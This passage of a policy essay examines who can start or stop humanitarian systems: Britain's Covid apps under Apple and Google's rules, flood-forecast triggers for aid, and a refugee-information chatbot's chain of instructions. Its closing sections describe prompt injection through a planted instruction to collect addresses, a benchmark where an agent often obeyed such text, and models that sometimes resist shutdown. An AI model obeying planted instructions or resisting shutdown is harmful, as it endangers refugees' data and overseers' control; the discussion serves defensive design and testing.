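| Distance | Average error of 0.5 metres, on simulated data | Gave a signal score, not a distance |
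| Duration | Inconsistent, and often too short | More consistent, but often too long |
| Expected release | Early July | Mid-August |

Neither version was good enough to release, but Gould and Bailie thought the second was easier to fix. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced the switch three days later. "Our app won't work, because Apple won't change their system," he said in *Health and Social Care Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). He added that the companies' system did not measure distance well enough.

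Apple's restrictions do not fully explain the 4%. Norway's first app also worked without the companies' system, and iPhones running it detected each other about half the time. Australia reported detection rates of up to 25–50% on iPhones. These figures come from different kinds of tests, but they suggest that the British app had faults of its own. In August, members of the original team said they had fixed these faults. Thompson forwarded their claim to the head of NHS Test and Trace and kept working on the replacement. It is unclear whether anyone tested the claim.

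The companies' system could use Bluetooth in ways that Apple denied to other apps, so the 99% figure mostly reflects that access and does not show that decentralised storage is better at detecting contacts. Apple could in principle have given a centralised app the same access, but it refused only on privacy grounds.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, advised that decentralised storage was preferable and that tracing apps did not need location data. Britain's information commissioner had unresolved concerns about the country's centralised app, including whether users could obtain the data it held on them. The replacement app avoided that problem because it kept no central database of personal data.

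The switch delayed the launch. The new app reached the public on 24 September, more than a month after the memo's target, and Thompson attributes about two weeks of the wait to government approvals. The centralised app's July date had depended on engineers solving a problem they had repeatedly failed to fix.

### The update that Apple and Google blocked

The England and Wales app also let people scan a code when they entered a pub or another venue. The phone kept the list of visits. If officials identified a venue as risky, they sent its details to every phone, and the app warned users who had been there at the time.

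In April 2021 the NHS planned to update its Covid app to ask users who tested positive to upload their list of visits, so that officials could find risky venues sooner. Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?* gives 8 April as the planned release date. Four days later, Meyer (2021) reported in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* that the companies had blocked the update. Their terms banned apps from sharing users' location data with a health authority, even if, as 9to5Google notes, sharing was optional.

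The existing app kept working, including the list of visits stored on the phone. Scotland had avoided the rule by putting venue check-ins in a separate app. Officials could therefore still collect venue histories, but not through the app that logged people's contacts. People who did not trust the check-in system could still receive exposure alerts. Norway's regulator had wanted users to have the same kind of choice between purposes. However, people needed two apps to get both services.

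### What the England and Wales app achieved

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023), which estimates that the app's contact tracing prevented about 1 million cases, 44,000 hospital admissions and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Under different assumptions, estimates of deaths prevented ranged from 4,600 to 13,000.

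The researchers multiplied five numbers for each day: how many people the app notified, what share of them were infected, how much of their infectious period remained before they would have found out some other way, how far they reduced risky contact, and how many later infections each would have caused. Because the app's data was anonymous, the researchers had to make assumptions about behaviour, for example that notified people cut risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant spread and by 40% afterwards. The team included staff from Zühlke, which built the app, and from the UK government's health security agency.

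A natural experiment makes the estimate more credible. In October 2020 a settings change caused the app to send 2.9 times as many notifications per infected user, and its estimated effect became 2.4 to 2.8 times as large. People the app had recently notified were also at least twice as likely to test positive as the average person over 16.

If the central estimate is right, turning off the app would have led to about 185 more deaths a week on average. The number would have varied greatly over the year, since the researchers assumed that 1.9% of recorded cases were fatal in the Alpha wave of winter 2020–21 and 0.2% in the Delta wave that followed. A delay in the summer of 2020, when infections were low, did much less harm than a similar delay in January 2021 would have. The estimate does not cover venue check-ins, so it cannot show how much the blocked update would have helped.

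Not everyone benefited from the apps. The Apple-Google system initially worked only on iPhones released after 2015. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, Britain's official inquiry reported in November 2026 that the apps had accessibility problems, particularly for digitally excluded groups.

Users could also turn off contact tracing, and unlike the Rohingya families who lost their rations when they refused fingerprinting, they could do so without losing food or other aid. Many may have done so in the summer of 2021, when large numbers of alerts told people to stay at home. The share of people over 16 with tracing switched on fell from 29% in June to 22% in September. The app can detect a contact only if both phones take part, so each person who switched off tracing also reduced protection for others, and a fall of that size reduces the contacts the app can detect by about 42%.

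### Switching off a region

Google and Apple's first FAQ on the system, *Exposure Notification FAQ v1.0*, states that the companies "can disable" it region by region once it is no longer needed. By September 2020 the wording was "will disable". Neither version specifies who decides when a region no longer needs the system, or how much notice its health authority will receive.

In practice, many health authorities closed their own apps first. In England and Wales, officials told users on 28 March 2023 that the app would close on 27 April, according to *NHS COVID-19 app statistics* (2023). Most of the remaining US state systems ended on 11 May, when the federal health emergency expired. Powers (2023) reports in *Successful COVID-19 exposure notification system shuts down in most states* that Apple, Google and the association of public health laboratories that ran the national servers withdrew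 their support for key components on the same day. It is hard to tell how many of these states would have kept their systems running if that support had continued.

At least one operator wanted to keep sending exposure alerts. Wehealth, whose app served Arizona, told users that alerts would stop on 18 September 2023 because Apple and Google were turning off the underlying system. Halai (2023) wrote in *Google & Apple have shut down Exposure Notifications*, "We had no choice or say in this matter." In Arizona that year, each positive report still led to an average of five alerts. Google's notice to developers, *Benachrichtigung zum COVID-19-Benachrichtigungs-API-Dienst*, gives the same date and mentions no regional exceptions, so the last stage was a general shutdown.

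Wehealth's app could still send information about local infection levels. Wehealth also began developing an alert system that would not need special support from the companies.

### Who had the better claim to stop an app

| | Norway's regulator | Apple and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Data protection law | Control of phone software and app stores |
| Process | Gave notice and 11 days to reply | Published rules that applied to every app |
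| Reason | The benefit did not justify the intrusion | The update broke a fixed rule on location data |
| Review | A right of appeal | No independent appeal in the published rules |
| Effect | Stopped the app and led to deletion of its data | Blocked one feature while the app kept running |

The regulator had a better claim to authority than the companies. Parliament had given it the power, and it had to explain how it weighed privacy against health. It could also change its decision if infections rose or the institute improved the app. The companies' rule applied regardless of infection rates and treated a voluntary list of pub visits the same as constant tracking.

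Elected governments therefore had a serious complaint. British ministers had to answer to Parliament and voters for deaths from the virus, but Apple and Google did not. Britain's project began before the companies announced their system, according to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), so Britain had not knowingly designed an app that broke their rules. Governments already let human tracers ask infected people about their movements, and Norwegian law requires people with an infectious disease to help identify their contacts. A legislature that had accepted that intrusion could reasonably object when two foreign companies prohibited a voluntary digital version.

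The companies' best defence is that their system ran in many countries, including some where the police might misuse a record of people's movements. If they had made an exception for Britain, other governments would have demanded one too. Users had also installed the app on the understanding that it would not share their location, which probably encouraged more people to use it. In a trial in the London borough of Newham, Thompson's team found that doubts about privacy and distrust of government were among the main barriers to downloads.

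The companies' privacy rule was good, but who should be able to change it is a separate question. They could have kept the ban as the default and allowed a time-limited exception if an independent data protection regulator approved it and published its reasons. Britain's information commissioner could have reviewed the venue update under this arrangement. The companies would still have had to make a political judgement about which countries' regulators were independent, but they would have had less discretion than when they alone decided whether a public health feature could go ahead.

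Suppliers of language models can put similar limits on their chatbots, and aid agencies have less bargaining power than the British government. WHO has no power to make a company keep a system running, but before signing a contract, an agency can ask the supplier to agree to written reasons and a notice period for any shutdown. The notice period should be long enough to set up the fallback. England and Wales gave app users a month's notice when the epidemic had eased, but a refugee camp in the middle of an outbreak might need much longer to recruit and train human tracers.

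## Stop rules agreed in advance: flood forecasts that release aid

An agency that settles notice periods and fallbacks before a crisis has less to argue about during it. *Anticipatory action* applies the same idea to relief money. Before the flood season, the parties agree on a forecast to watch, a *trigger* (the forecast threshold for releasing aid), each agency's tasks, and the funding for them. Some plans also include a *stop mechanism*, a rule for calling off the action if the danger passes.

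Anticipation Hub's *FbF Practitioners Manual*, a Red Cross guide, describes an ideal in which no decisions remain once the forecast reaches the trigger. Parties that disagree about who should control a system may still be able to agree on when it should act.

### The Jamuna flood of July 2020

In 2020, the UN tried using flood forecasts to release aid in five districts along the Jamuna, as the Brahmaputra is called in northern Bangladesh. Its plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), had two triggers, both tied to a single river gauge at Bahadurabad.

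The readiness trigger required a more than 50% chance, forecast ten days ahead, that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second over three days, which happens about once in five years. The forecast could come from GloFAS, a global system that feeds weather forecasts into a model of rivers, or from Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre. The activation trigger required the government centre's five-day model to predict water 0.85 metres above the official danger level of 19.5 metres. Both triggers used conventional weather and river models, not modern AI.

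The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which governments pay into, set aside $5.34 million. WFP was to receive $4.25 million, mainly for cash payments. UNFPA, the UN's reproductive health agency, was to receive $589,084 for health and hygiene kits, and FAO $500,000 for animal feed, veterinary care and watertight storage drums.

A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day. When the team confirmed a trigger, the fund would send out approval letters it had already signed. The UN's most senior official in the country could then call a meeting with the agencies and the government, but only to coordinate the work. The plan allowed no changes to the projects at that stage.

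Agencies had to return any unspent money if the activation trigger had not been met by 31 October, and the fund guaranteed only one payout in two years.

OCHA, the Bangladesh Red Crescent and the international Red Cross federation (IFRC) had instead revised the thresholds before the season, after analysts at OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data tested the two models against past floods. Both triggers would still have fired in only about 40% of past cases, the readiness trigger alone in 30%, and the activation trigger alone in the other 30%. On those figures, three in seven payouts would have come without the ten-day warning that agencies needed to prepare.

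In 2020 the sequence worked as planned. The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June. The river forecast reached the readiness trigger on 4 July and the activation trigger on 11 July. WFP began sending cash on 14 July, three days before the river was forecast to peak at the gauge. In 2019, cash from the same fund had reached families about 100 days after the flood peaked. The Jamuna triggers released money again in July 2024, according to OCHA's *In Bangladesh, CERF helped people prepare for the worst* (2024).

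### What the early cash achieved

Each household received 4,500 taka, about $53, or two weeks' spending on food. WFP paid through bKash, one of 16 mobile-money services in Bangladesh, because it had no time to contract others. WFP aimed to pay 40,000 households, reached 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434. Households on the same lists whose bKash accounts were missing, blocked or inactive received nothing.

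This exclusion gave researchers a comparison group. For *The Importance of Being Early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a phone survey 10 to 12 weeks after the transfers, covering 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded.

| Outcome | Households without the transfer | Estimated effect of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Adults went a full day without eating during the flood | 29% | 18 points lower |
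| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 6 points higher |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 4 points higher |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 4 points higher |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.03 | 0.38 higher |

The largest effect is one of the least certain, because it comes from a smaller survey in December that asked people to remember July. By December, the two groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, though adults in the households that had been paid were eating better.

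The researchers could not assign the cash at random, and they had no records of income or wealth from before the flood. The households that received cash were slightly better educated, but the gains in welfare were similar among respondents with no schooling. More importantly, the study compared early cash with no cash, so it cannot show that $53 before a flood does more good than $53 a week after it. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning, since only 60% of the comparison group said they had received a warning.

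The forecast was accurate, and the choice of payment company probably excluded more families than any forecasting error did. Of the households surveyed, 97% had access to some kind of digital wallet, so a second company could have reached many of the families WFP left out.

### Calling off the action

National Red Cross and Red Crescent societies write their triggers and tasks into *early action protocols*. Anticipation Hub's *Getting ahead of Tropical Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar* (2026) describes the stop mechanism in Madagascar's cyclone protocol. The protocol starts when the government's weather office forecasts that a cyclone with winds above 118 kilometres per hour will make landfall within 48 to 72 hours. It calls for another check of the forecasts between 48 and 24 hours before landfall, which can confirm, adjust or stop the action.

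If the cyclone has changed course and volunteers have not yet mobilised communities, the Red Cross can halt distributions and return the goods to its warehouses. Once people know that help is coming, the Red Cross continues whatever the forecast shows, because withdrawing promised aid could cause social tension. Anticipation Hub does not name the person who decides whether to stop. There was no reason to stop for Cyclone Gezani. The Malagasy Red Cross activated the protocol on 9 February 2026, and the cyclone struck two days later and killed at least 31 people.

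If the forecast changes after the cut-off, the loss falls on the funder instead of on families. A family that has already moved its animals or turned down other work would lose more from a cancelled payment than the fund would lose by making it. In most of the disputes over registration and food aid, a stop harmed the people who needed help.

The Philippine Red Cross's typhoon protocol has no stop mechanism. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024) gives the short lead time as the reason, since the Red Cross has three days to act before a typhoon.

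Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) examined a simpler type of protocol that national societies had activated five times by June 2025. The expected disaster arrived in Kazakhstan, Greece and Nigeria, but not in Djibouti or Nepal. In Djibouti the forecast reached the flood trigger on 14 November 2023, and the national society carried out its early actions from 16 to 23 November, but the flood peak never came. The IFRC's money took a week to arrive, so the society had to start with its own funds.

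Pakistan had the opposite problem in September 2025. The Red Crescent was monitoring the Kabul River, which never reached the trigger, while cloudbursts caused severe floods outside the area the protocol covered. Two other rivers had reached the triggers of a second, larger protocol in late August, but the IFRC had not given that protocol final approval. The German Red Cross and the German government paid for its actions instead.

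### False alarms and missed floods

A lower trigger catches more floods but causes more false alarms. The best trigger level depends on how much good the aid does when no flood comes.

Suppose a region has a severe flood in 20 seasons out of 100, and each payout costs $1 million. If a flood follows, early aid does $600,000 more good than the same aid delivered afterwards. If no flood follows, cash still helps poor families, but the fund would have done $200,000 more good by keeping it for a real flood. Supplies such as sandbags and emergency animal feed are much less useful without a flood, so sending them on a false alarm loses $900,000.

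| Trigger | Floods caught | False alarms | Net gain from cash | Net gain from goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 20 | $6.8 million | −$7.2 million |
| Middle | 15 | 6 | $7.8 million | $3.6 million |
| High | 10 | 1 | $5.8 million | $5.1 million |

Acting on a forecast is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is greater than L ÷ (L + G), where L is the loss from a false alarm and G is the gain from acting in time. This threshold is 25% for cash (0.2 ÷ 0.8) and 60% for goods (0.9 ÷ 1.5). A single trigger for both would therefore release cash too rarely or goods too often.

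A stop mechanism changes the result for goods, but not for cash that families have already received. Suppose a final check stops shipments for four of the middle trigger's six false alarms and, by mistake, for one of the 15 real floods, and each return to the warehouse costs $100,000. The net gain rises from $3.6 million to $6.1 million, which makes the middle trigger better than the high one.

The example leaves out two harms of false alarms. People who prepare for a flood that never comes may ignore the next warning. Where a fund guarantees only one payout in two years, as in Bangladesh, a false alarm can use up that payout before the next real flood.

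### Cash released on Google's forecasts

By 2024, aid organisations were using AI forecasts to trigger aid. Google's Flood Hub uses machine learning to predict river floods, and governments and charities can use it for free. In June 2024, Google.org gave the International Rescue Committee and GiveDirectly $4.6 million to pay 7,500 people ahead of floods in the Nigerian states of Kogi and Adamawa (International Rescue Committee, 2024).

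GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes the scheme in Kogi, where the charity chose six flood-prone wards containing 53 communities. JBA Global Resilience, a flood-modelling firm, turned Google's forecasts into maps. The trigger was a forecast that water would cover 20% of a community's area. Every day, staff compared the forecasts with residents' reports of water levels. GiveDirectly says these reports helped it catch early floods that the AI might have missed.

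Between 29 August and 6 October, GiveDirectly sent $105 each to 3,250 people. The flood peaked on 21 October. GiveDirectly had paused payments in two wards to resolve doubts about people's identities, and it paid the 1,400 people affected on 24 October, three days after the peak. Its summary nevertheless counts all 4,600 recipients as paid before the peak. The pause may have kept money from impostors, but almost a third of recipients got their money too late to prepare for the peak.

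All 53 communities flooded, but this is better evidence for GiveDirectly's choice of places than for the trigger, because the wards flood often and a rule that simply paid everyone in August would have had the same record. The earliest payments went out 53 days before the peak, so some families may have spent the money long before then. GiveDirectly reports that the share of recipients facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%, but that was after a second payment of $210, and it gives no figures for similar people who received nothing.

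GiveDirectly's account does not identify anyone with a formal right to override the trigger. In practice GiveDirectly had that power, since its staff weighed the residents' reports against the forecast and paused the payments. Google could have stopped providing forecasts, but it did not control the payments. Residents could supply evidence but had no vote on whether to pause.

The International Rescue Committee gave the Nigerian government a larger part in an earlier pilot, in Adamawa in 2022. It set the thresholds with three government water and weather agencies and contacted them on 21 July to confirm the rise in the river before releasing any money. When it paid 725 households on 27 July, flash floods had already cut off three of the six communities, and people had to come by boat to collect their cash. It is unclear how much of the delay came from seeking confirmation. By 2024 the organisation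 had added Google's forecasts to the trigger for 3,000 households in the state, according to *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* (Diaz and Royz, 2025).

### Room for local judgement

A fixed trigger can prevent people who know the river from acting on what they see. In Pakistan the damage was obvious, but the protocol covered the wrong places. After an earlier flood pilot, GiveDirectly reported that it could not respond in the hardest-hit villages. It concluded that it needed more freedom to choose where to pay, and more than one trigger, because heavy rain can flood a village even when the river stays low.

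Defenders of fixed triggers reply that judgement causes delay. An official who releases money for a flood that never comes may be blamed, and so has reason to wait until the danger is certain. According to the German Red Cross's *Forecast-based Financing*, standard procedures remove that fear because the official only followed the agreed rule. Local people can also contribute to the plans before the season. The Philippine Red Cross, for example, consulted people in 25 provinces about which early actions would help. Once a typhoon is on its way, village committees check the list of recipients.

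The reply is persuasive about the decision to start, but it does not justify ignoring a flood that the trigger missed. The Philippine protocol releases the money when any of three forecast thresholds is met, and local judgement cannot cancel that release. Sensibly, it also lets a working group of Red Cross specialists activate the plan without the trigger, under certain conditions, when the group judges that early action could prevent serious harm.

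The Philippine Red Cross used similar flexibility before Typhoon Paeng in October 2022. IFRC's *Philippines*, an update on that operation, reports that the Red Cross asked to activate its protocol with 56 hours' notice, less than the rules required, after local branches confirmed that they could act in time.

The fund drains faster when more people can start a payout, so the rules should name who has that power and limit how much they can spend. The IFRC's review found that its guidance should explain who may activate a protocol when the forecast has not met the formal trigger.

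### Who can start and who can stop

Plans tend to be clearer about who or what starts the action than about who can stop it.

| Plan | What starts the action | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2020 | The government's river forecast, once the Red Crescent confirms it | Nobody named after the activation trigger |
| Philippines, 2024 | Any of three forecast thresholds, or the Red Cross working group | Nobody, because there is no stop mechanism |
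| Kogi, Nigeria, 2024 | A forecast that 20% of a community's area will flood | GiveDirectly, in practice |
| Madagascar, 2026 | The government weather office's forecast | The protocol sets a time for the decision; Anticipation Hub names no decision-maker |

Governments have a recognised role in most of these plans because their forecasts trigger the payments. In Mozambique the government's role is more direct. The national disaster institute issued a formal declaration on 9 February 2026 to start early action for Cyclone Gezani, and the Red Cross then carried out selected "no regret" measures, which are useful even if the storm misses. Anticipation Hub's *The Mozambique Red Cross Society implements anticipatory actions* describes the sequence.

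Donors use most of their power before the season, when they approve the plan and set the budget. In Bangladesh, that early commitment left the fund little room to delay the money in July. A donor can still decline to renew the plan the following year, but it would have to decide before anyone knew how high the river would rise.

### Why agreement was easier, and what conflict would change

The parties in Bangladesh all wanted to reduce flood losses, and none had an obvious interest in a false reading of the river. The gauge gave a single number, and within two weeks everyone could see whether the forecast had been right. A famine forecast like the one US officials had withdrawn rests on many more judgements, so a party that dislikes the result has more to dispute.

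The trigger also replaces the votes in the earlier example, so no party can vote in bad faith. But if the forecast is wrong, every party acts on the same error.

Some of this can work in a country at war. The International Rescue Committee ran its flood scheme with government help in Adamawa, which it counts among the three Nigerian states that the insurgency has hit hardest. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre (2025) has published a toolkit for anticipatory action in fragile and conflict-affected places.

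The method is much weaker when the event to forecast is the conflict itself. In March 2025 the IFRC approved the Colombian Red Cross's protocol for helping people displaced by armed conflict. Its triggers include official documents, such as the minutes of a conflict victims' committee. The plan aims to start helping people within 72 hours, but armed groups' influence can delay or suppress these documents. Anyone who blocks them can therefore stop the aid without openly refusing it.

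Floods in the divided country of the earlier examples would fall between these cases. In the dry season, before either side knew which bank would suffer more, the government and the armed movement might agree on the river level that would release aid. With a satellite-based forecast, neither side would control the trigger, and an outside fund could hold the money. But even with this agreement, the movement could block the trucks the day after the forecast reached the trigger if it thought that flooding would weaken the government's side more than its own.

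Payments by phone would need no trucks, but either side could shut down the network or take a share of the cash. The agency could try to deter this by making payments on each bank of the river depend on access to the other. Families would then lose aid because of what their rulers had done, as they did in Sana'a in 2019. It would be safer to keep paying the families and withhold something the rulers want for themselves, such as equipment for a ministry.

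## Language models: whose instructions a refugee-information chatbot follows

A refugee-information chatbot built on a language model works from written instructions, which may come from several parties. The company that trained the model sets some rules, the aid agency adds its own, and the person seeking help makes requests. When these conflict, the model's training largely determines which ones it follows.

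Signpost, the International Rescue Committee's information service, has reached more than 20 million people since 2015. By 2024, the IRC was testing an AI assistant for it. Unlike a fingerprint register or a poverty formula, the assistant uses a language model, so lessons from it apply directly to other aid chatbots.

### How a question becomes an answer

Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes an early version of the assistant, using the example of a man in Baghdad who asks over WhatsApp how to get a passport. Software called a router identifies what kind of help he wants and picks out the search words. It turns these into a list of numbers representing their meaning, then searches nearly 30,000 articles written by Signpost for those with similar lists. This method, *retrieval-augmented generation*, lets a model answer from chosen documents instead of relying only on its training.

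The software sends the question and the matching extracts to a language model, along with 166 standing rules. One rule requires the model to answer only if the library contains the answer, and otherwise to explain the limits of its knowledge. Another automated tool then checks the model's draft against 58 further rules and rewrites anything that breaks them.

Some of the rules don't specify who is in charge. One tells the AI to "never fabricate fake sources unless specifically instructed to", but doesn't specify whose instructions count. Having so many checks can also cause false alarms. If each of the 58 wrongly flagged 1% of sound answers, and their errors were independent, 44% of sound answers would be rewritten. Letting any one of four parties stop a food distribution had the same drawback.

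In the pilots, staff reviewed every draft before it went out. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the customer-service software from Zendesk, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). Using several suppliers gives Signpost alternatives if one withdraws.

Some of these companies also support the project. The International Rescue Committee lists Anthropic, Google.org and Zendesk among the partners that have provided computing, tools, technical help or early funding. The project's other funders include the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and, according to Elrha's *Artificial Intelligence*, the UK Humanitarian Innovation Hub. A company that is both donor and supplier can affect the service by ending its support or changing its model.

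### What the pilots measured

Staff in the pilots reported working about 70% faster with the assistant, according to Annan. The extra speed is useful only if reviewers still catch the bad drafts. At the final pass rate of 77%, 230 out of 1,000 drafts would fail Signpost's standards. A reviewer who caught nine in ten of those would let 23 through, while one who caught half would let 115 through. Someone clearing a long queue of fluent, mostly correct answers may well end up catching closer to half.

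*AI that Works for All*, the impact report of a funding challenge that supported the project, reports that the assistant has served 9,202 people and describes pilots in Kenya, Greece, Italy, El Salvador, Mexico and Libya. Mandefro (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, reports 1.9 million users for Signpost AI, about 200 times as many. This larger figure probably includes people who used Signpost's wider service, so the smaller one is a better guide to how much experience the IRC has with the AI itself.

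By 2026 the IRC had turned the assistant into a platform for building AI agents and had piloted agents in eight countries. Most of these agents help staff, but in some places they deal with the public directly. Signpost had planned to complete a risk assessment by May 2025 to help managers decide whether to allow direct contact. Coppi (2026) reports in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* that Signpost's automated chatbots handle only low-risk questions. It is unclear how many people now receive replies that no member of staff has read.

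Software may also misjudge which questions are low-risk. A passport question looks routine, but if the man is hiding from the government that issues the passport, a visit to its consulate could reveal where he lives. Whoever sorts the questions therefore partly controls which answers a person can stop.

### How developers rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The company revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the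 developer.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, essentially unchanged. Instructions at the highest level, called root, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and the weakest rules, called guidelines, give way when context suggests they should.

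An earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, also gave no authority by default to quoted text, attached files or search results (OpenAI, 2025). The model should use such text as information without following any instructions in it. The same version contained red lines against using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation. Mowshowitz reports that these red lines have not changed.

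OpenAI does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. It argues that if it trained them to do so, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. An aid agency therefore cannot assume that a model will apply impartiality or neutrality unprompted, and should write these principles into its own rules.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, *operators* (organisations that build services on the model) and users. Under the constitution, the model should treat an operator rather like a trusted employer and a user like a trusted adult member of the public. Operators may limit what the model does for users but may not turn it against them. Whatever the operator's instructions, the model should by default tell users what it cannot help with and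 give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also refuse to help with clearly illegal acts against users, such as unauthorised data collection.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI relies more on rules of action, while Anthropic relies more on character. Each party in a relief operation has a similar position under both approaches.

| Party | Position in OpenAI's ranking | Position in Anthropic's ranking | Other ways to influence the chatbot |
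|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Writes the Spec | Most trusted principal | Change or withdraw the model |
| Aid agency | Developer | Operator | Choose the articles, or stop the service |
| Refugee | User | User | Complain, or stop using it |
| Host ministry | None | None | Put pressure on the agency, or run its own chatbot |
| Donor | None | None | Set conditions on a grant |

These positions depend on how the software is set up, not on legal authority. Neither a recognised government nor an armed movement holds any of these positions in an aid agency's chatbot, but either would be the developer or operator of one it built itself.

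A refugee's position also depends on how their message reaches the model. If the software passes it on as a user's message, the model should treat it as a request from a principal. If a staff member pastes it into a drafting tool, the staff member becomes the user and the refugee's words become quoted text with no authority. The refugee may then lose protections that the developer wrote for users, even though they are the one who must live with the answer. An agency can avoid this by stating in the model's standing rules who the refugee is and whose interests the reply must serve.

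### A ministry wants refugees told to return

Suppose a host ministry asks an agency to make its chatbot tell refugees that their home country is safe. The ministry needs the agency's help because the model does not take instructions from the ministry. If the agency adds the claim to the chatbot's rules, the model will receive it as an instruction from the developer or operator, which it would normally follow.

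The companies' rules on honesty offer some protection. If the chatbot's library contains a recent report of fighting in the refugee's home town, the model has grounds to reject the instruction or at least mention the report. But chatbots like Signpost's draw their answers from their libraries. If the agency also replaced the report with the ministry's assurances, the model would have nothing to contradict them and could mislead people without breaking any of its rules.

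The agency's choice of articles therefore matters more than the model's ranking of instructions. The agency could reasonably publish the ministry's procedure for voluntary return, as long as it named the ministry as the source and put independent evidence about conditions beside it. It should not rely on the ministry's word alone to say that return is safe. It should also not withhold practical information about returning, since many refugees want to go home. Mowshowitz quotes guidance in the new Spec that suits this case: the model may point out consequences a person has overlooked, but should not make the person's decision.

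If the ministry builds its own chatbot, it controls both the chatbot's rules and its document library. OpenAI's red line against manipulation would still apply, but someone at OpenAI would have to notice that seemingly ordinary immigration advice was false. Refugees would be safer if they could compare the chatbot's answers with those of a service the ministry did not run.

### A donor asks for the chat logs

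A donor might ask for the conversation logs to check that its money is paying for good advice. The model's ranking of instructions hardly matters here, because agency staff can export the logs from a database without involving the model. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec puts more emphasis at root level on not exposing private information. That rule would help only if someone asked an AI agent to search or send the logs, not if a person attached them to an email.

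The donor's power comes from the grant, and the agency's best defence is to keep little that could identify anyone. It could delete names and phone numbers soon after each conversation, then give the donor totals by topic and language. It should withhold small totals, because a table showing that one person in a small town asked how to leave an armed group could be enough to identify them.

However, totals do not show whether the advice was good, and a donor has a fair claim to know. An independent reviewer could read a sample of the advice at the agency's office and report only the scores. The donor could also use these scores to check the agency's own pass rates, which the agency has an interest in making look good.

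### A refugee asks the bot to stop using their data

As a user, a refugee can tell the chatbot to stop referring to something they said earlier. Getting the data erased is harder because copies may exist in the messaging app, the agency's case records, the supplier's logs and the examples staff saved for testing. A chatbot without access to these systems cannot delete the copies, and if it said it had, the refugee might wrongly feel safe.

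Under both companies' rankings, the agency's instruction to keep records normally outweighs a user's request to stop. But where data protection law gives the refugee a right to erasure, the agency must respect that right regardless of how the model ranks instructions. The chatbot should explain what it can do and pass the request to a staff member, with a deadline for answering.

A chatbot's memory can also reveal private information when people share a phone. Newsroom America reports that the revised Spec has new guidance on how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. This suits someone with a private phone, but in a camp several relatives may share one, and a chatbot that mentions a woman's earlier question about domestic violence could reveal it to her husband. An aid agency should therefore turn memory off unless the person asks for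 it.

Someone who refuses to have their conversation stored should still get answers, unlike the Rohingya families who lost food aid when they refused biometrics. But if the agency keeps no record of a conversation, it cannot later investigate a dangerous answer or warn the person who received it. Keeping records for a short period, perhaps a few weeks, would allow time for most corrections.

### The agency shuts the bot down in a crisis

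The agency can end the assistant's role without the model's cooperation by no longer sending it questions. Corrigibility matters more for an AI agent partway through a task, such as sending messages to thousands of people. OpenAI's new Spec requires its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, according to Mowshowitz. It also bars them from getting round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work. Tests suggest that leading models usually, but not always, accept shutdown when their instructions are clear.

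Signpost's human moderators could answer messages without the assistant, but more slowly. If staff handle 70% more messages an hour with it, a team that answers 1,700 a day would manage only 1,000 without it. If demand stayed the same, nearly 5,000 messages would be waiting after a week. If a crisis doubled demand to 3,400 a day, 2,400 messages would go unanswered each day without the assistant, compared with 1,700 with it.

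Shutting down the chatbot may not remove the error. Suppose it recommends an evacuation road that an armed group closed that morning. If the mistake comes from an old article, moderators who use the same library of articles will repeat it. The agency should first withdraw the article and send a correction to everyone who received the advice. It could block automated answers about roads while the chatbot continues to help with passports and school places. Shutting it down completely makes more sense when staff cannot find the cause or when errors appear across many topics.

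### Whether models keep to the rankings

A published ranking describes what a company intends, but models can depart from it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* explains that language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. This makes *prompt injection* possible, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or document that the model will read. For example, an article in a refugee service's library could contain a hidden instruction for the chatbot to collect people's addresses.

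The review describes a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues that tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases of this kind. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in about a quarter of cases, and did so more often when the attacker reinforced the wording. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. Developers have since trained models to give more weight to instructions from trusted sources, and OpenAI's revised Spec lists manipulation by third parties as one of its main risks.

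An agency can use the same design to test its own chatbot by planting false orders in copies of its articles, writing user requests that conflict with its rules, and counting how often the model follows the wrong party. The test should also include ordinary requests, because a model that ignored all users would be useless but still pass every conflict test.

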